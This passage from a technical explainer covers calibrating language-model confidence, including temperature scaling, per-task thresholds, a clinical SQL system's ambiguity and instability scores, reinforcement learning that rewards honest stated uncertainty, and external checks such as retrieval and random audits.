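Temperature scaling is a common form of recalibration and needs a more careful description. A model computes a raw number, or logit, $z_i$ for each option $i$ and converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant $T$ first:

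$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose the temperature $T$ that minimises the average loss on labelled questions. A value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With two options, $T=2$ lowers a confidence of 0.97 to 0.85 and one of 0.99 to 0.91. The option with the largest logit stays the same, so the model's answer never changes.

Temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of questions by confidence when there are two options, but it can change the ranking when there are more. Suppose the model assigns 0.60 to the leading option on one question and spreads the rest evenly over nine others. On another question, it assigns 0.58 to the leading option, 0.42 to one other and almost nothing to the rest. At $T=2$ the leading probabilities become about 0.29 and 0.54, so the order reverses. Temperature scaling can therefore shift the AUROC slightly, in either direction.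 But two questions with identical logits still get identical confidence, whether or not the answers are right.

A developer who sees only text can apply temperature scaling to the shares of sampled answers by raising each share to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. But when the samples are unanimous, the share is 1 and stays at 1 for every $T$, so the 60 confident errors would keep a confidence of 100 per cent. Reporting the measured accuracy of the band instead avoids this problem.

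Sampling temperature also divides the logits, for each token the model generates. This changes which answers the model gives, so a threshold set at one sampling temperature may not hold at another.

### One threshold, two error rates

A confidence score can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on every task in that average. Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026) found a clear case with MMDM, a benchmark of 5,448 questions in 16 categories, from world knowledge to choosing software tools. They tested 28 decision models, which assign probabilities to a list of options in one step without writing out reasoning. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave its top option, not as agreement between samples.

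The table counts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9.

| Model | Task | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Choosing a retrieval strategy | 123 | 97.6% |
| Jev | Recognising an emotion | 50 | 50.0% |
| OpenJev | Choosing a database query | 55 | 100% |
| OpenJev | Recognising an emotion | 38 | 63.2% |

Jev's average confidence was almost identical on its two tasks, 0.969 and 0.968. Pooling the tasks gives 145 right answers out of 173, or 84 per cent, which understates accuracy on one task and greatly overstates it on the other. If a developer used the pooled figure to set a confidence threshold of 0.9, half of the emotion answers above it would be wrong.

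Pooling also makes the calibration error look smaller. Jev's ECE was 0.054 over all the shared questions but 0.106 when Shen and colleagues computed it within each category and averaged the results. Its confidence was 38.6 percentage points above its accuracy on emotion questions and 29.0 points below it on questions about ordering the steps of a workflow. These opposite errors partly cancel when they fall in the same confidence bin.

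Some of the emotion "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous texts. The models had to choose one label among closely related emotions, and the best of the 28 chose the reference label only 64 per cent of the time. Ambiguity would change the explanation for these errors but not the need for a separate threshold, because a confidence of 0.97 in any one label is too high if the labels are this debatable.

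The pooled figure also depends on what users ask. If emotion questions rose from 29 to 50 per cent of Jev's confident answers, accuracy above the threshold would fall from 84 to 74 per cent, even with the model unchanged. Replacing the model can also change calibration. Among five models tested on the same 3,537 questions, ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.125, and more accurate models were not always better calibrated. OpenJev, for example, was more accurate than Intern-Decision but had a slightly higher ECE.

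### A clinical system with few confident errors

Low uncertainty can be a good sign that an answer is correct when a model is mostly right. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) studied a system at the drug company Bayer that turns epidemiologists' questions into SQL database queries. The questions are often ambiguous. For example, in "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", "over 18" could refer to age now or age at diagnosis.

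The system wrote several interpretations of each question, generated three queries for each interpretation, ran them and put the results into words. An ambiguity score measured how much the interpretations differed. An instability score measured how much the answers still varied once the interpretation was fixed, much like residual uncertainty. To compute it, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi removed the similarity between answers that the interpretations explain:

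$$S=W_{RR}-W_{RI}\,(W_{II}+\epsilon I)^{-1}\,W_{IR}$$

Here $W_{RR}$ holds the similarities between answers, $W_{II}$ holds those between interpretations, and $W_{RI}$ and $W_{IR}$ record which answer came from which interpretation. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the small constant $\epsilon$ makes the inverse possible. The instability score is an entropy computed from a smoothed version of $S$.

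They divided 2,180 cases at the median of each score.

| Ambiguity | Instability | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 542 | 8 | 1.5% |
| High | Low | 548 | 18 | 3.3% |
| Low | High | 550 | 21 | 3.8% |
| High | High | 540 | 48 | 8.9% |

The error rate in the least uncertain group was 1.5 per cent, a tenth of the rate in the worked example. This is probably because the models were right in 95.6 per cent of all cases, so few repeated mistakes were possible.

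The proposed routing rule, which sends only the high–high group to a human reviewer, catches 48 of the 95 errors. The other 47 make up 2.9 per cent of the 1,640 answers that go out unreviewed. Reviewing everything except the low–low group would miss only 8 errors, but it would mean checking three-quarters of all answers. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi consider their proposed rule insufficient for fully automated triage.

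The 1.5 per cent error rate is also less certain than it would be with 542 independent cases, because the cases come from only 109 questions, which five models answered under four versions of the system. One misleading question could account for all eight errors. The group boundaries are medians of the same data, so the rate still needs to be tested on new questions.

The study gives good reason to test scores on the system that will be deployed. In an earlier test, which supplied the interpretations instead of generating them, instability had an AUROC of 0.762, against 0.600 for the overall entropy, meaning the entropy of all the answers together. Much of that gap depended on how strongly the method smoothed the similarities, and with lighter smoothing the figures were 0.746 and 0.742. In the deployment test, the overall entropy scored higher, at 0.687 against 0.648 for instability, but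 the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval for the overall entropy was wide, from 0.63 to 0.74, because only 95 of the 2,180 cases were errors. A development set for an accurate model therefore has to be large, mainly so that it contains enough errors.

Sampling temperature also affected the AUROC of instability for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the test with supplied interpretations, it rose from 0.611 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.744 at 1.5, then fell to 0.622 at 2.0. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi suggest that more random sampling exposed mistakes that the model otherwise repeated. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such pattern, and they attribute its errors to consistently wrong answers.

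### Training models to express doubt

Further training can produce a better confidence score, whereas recalibration adjusts an existing one. Three studies from 2026 trained what a model writes about its own certainty. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some responses more than others and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Such training might help catch confident errors, since a model could learn to write "20 per cent" beside an answer that it gives every time. Good average calibration doesn't prove that this happens, so a developer would still need to check stated confidence on questions where the model's sampled answers all agree.

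Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state a confidence $c$ after each answer. The reward was $2c-c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$q(2c-c^2)-(1-q)c^2 = 2qc-c^2$$

which is highest when $c=q$. With a 60 per cent chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating certainty earns 0.20. An honest estimate is therefore the best policy.

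On factual questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent. The trained model's Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, was 0.166, where lower is better. Stating 36 per cent confidence for every answer would have scored 0.23, so the model's confidence helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Guo and colleagues also report that the share of errors stated with more than 70 per cent confidence fell from 88.6 to 3.9 per cent. They define this category by confidence but also describe using a language model to sort the errors without regard to confidence, so the exact figures are harder to interpret than the drop in ECE.

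A second version trained the model to write an uncertainty marker partway through its reasoning, early enough for a controller to look something up. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Writing the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below 57 per cent.

Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38 to 59 per cent, leaving about four in ten without a warning. Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 28.5 per cent, but part of that gain may come from formatting, because the untrained model finished with a proper answer line only 59 per cent of the time, compared with almost always after training. On the development set, a controller that combined the marker with a classifier on the model's internal activations sent 576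 of 653 wrong answers to retrieval and left the other 77 unchecked.

When a model answers a question about a picture, a single confidence score doesn't distinguish the risk that it misread the image from the risk that it reasoned badly from a correct reading. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains models to give separate confidences for reading the image and for reasoning, then combines them with a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average. A visual confidence of 0.9 and a reasoning confidence of 0.3 give 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.60.

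They had no labels for whether the model had read a picture correctly, so they built a substitute from two signals. One is how much the model's predictions change when 80 per cent of the image is hidden. If they don't change, the description probably didn't come from the image. The other signal is the entropy of the tokens in the description. The training set contained 12,000 questions with known answers. The table gives averages over thirteen benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-4B. The middle row is RLCR, an earlier method whose reward is mathematically the same as the one Guo and colleagues used for stated confidence.

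| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR, one confidence | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| VL-Calibration, two confidences | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning with a confidence reward, and the visual signal adds a smaller but useful amount. Asking for two confidences without supervising the visual one made almost no difference. The figures for the untrained model need caution because it had an accuracy of 51.4 per cent and an ECE of 0.773 on a geometry benchmark, while a model that always reported full confidence would have an ECE of only 0.486 at that accuracy.

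Xiao and colleagues tested false confidence most directly by removing the pictures from questions that require them. Average confidence was 0.70 before training, 0.53 with RLCR and 0.22 with VL-Calibration. Confident errors remained, though. In a manual review of 1,000 samples, wrong answers with relatively high confidence most often occurred because the model described something not in the picture. Calibration after training also varied widely between tasks, from an ECE of 0.017 on everyday photographs to 0.335 on university-level questions, so even a model trained for calibration needs a development set for each task.

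Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can identify why they are uncertain. For each of the more than 3,500 questions in their benchmark, UA-Bench, a model must answer, report that the question lacks a definite answer, or report that the question exceeds its own ability. This distinction is useful in practice because a system can ask for clarification when a question is unclear or use a tool when it is too hard. Most of the 18 models tested were better at identifying faulty questions than at reporting their own limits, and they often reported those limits less when they reasoned in writing.

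To train this ability, Ren and colleagues rewrote mathematics problems to make them extremely hard or to remove necessary information. They mixed these with ordinary problems in a set of 5,000. A right answer or a correct report earned 1 point, an admission of inability on a solvable problem earned 0, and anything else lost 1. On ordinary problems, answering therefore has a higher expected score than admitting inability only when the chance of being right exceeds 50 per cent.

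For Qwen3-4B, the score for admitting inability rose from 23.3 to 53.5 on mathematics and from 7.6 to 20.7 on factual questions, with no loss of accuracy. The score is an F1 that combines how many of its failures the model admits with how rarely it admits inability on faulty questions. By this definition, a score of 20.7 means that the model admitted inability on between 12 and 23 per cent of the factual questions it failed. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer or called the question faulty. Training on mathematics evidently transfers only partly to factual questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on solvable problems alone lowered the same two scores to 13.3 and 1.7.

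### Checks that do not depend on confidence

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time with high stated confidence, and other models make the same mistake, none of the scores described here will reveal the error, so finding it requires information from outside the models.

A calculator is the simplest example, but it checks only the arithmetic. In the goldfish problem, it will catch the error if a model writes 7 + 12 − 15 = 3, but not if the model misreads the story and writes 7 + 12 + 15 = 34, because that sum is correct. Running a database query has the same limit, because a query can run without errors and still count the wrong patients.

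Retrieval checks an answer against documents, so it can correct a model's confident errors. But systems often save money by retrieving only when the model seems uncertain, which leaves those errors unchecked. Retrieval can also make answers more consistent without making them right. In the clinical study, retrieving examples lowered the median instability of right answers, as intended, but it also halved the median for wrong answers, from 0.104 to 0.052. For the model GPT-OSS, the median for wrong answers fell from 0.296 to 0.025. When the system had already clarified the questions, adding retrieval reduced that model's accuracy from 98.2 to 92.7 per cent, which is 6 more errors in 109 questions. A developer who adds retrieval should therefore remeasure the error rate in the least uncertain band.

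A random audit tracks the error rate without relying on any score. The developer sends a reviewer a fixed share of confident answers, whatever their uncertainty. If the true error rate is 15 per cent, auditing 200 answers gives an estimate accurate to about 5 percentage points either way, which is enough to detect a rise to 25 per cent after an update but not a rise to 17 per cent.

Labels are the main expense. If an expert needs two minutes for each answer, checking the 400 unanimous answers in the worked example takes over 13 hours, and each separate task needs its own labels. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper but can still be expensive. Xiao and colleagues estimate that using Gemini 3 Pro to judge picture descriptions, at $0.03 per judgement, would have cost $43,200 for one training run. They used a substitute signal instead, which added about 11 per cent to the training time.

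A judge model that has learned the same falsehood as the model it grades will mark the confident error as correct, so the least uncertain band will appear to contain fewer errors than it does. Human labels for a sample of that band are therefore more useful than the same number spread over the whole development set. But human labels also contain mistakes, and if they were as unreliable as SVAMP's, developers could not confirm an error rate as low as the clinical system's 1.5 per cent.
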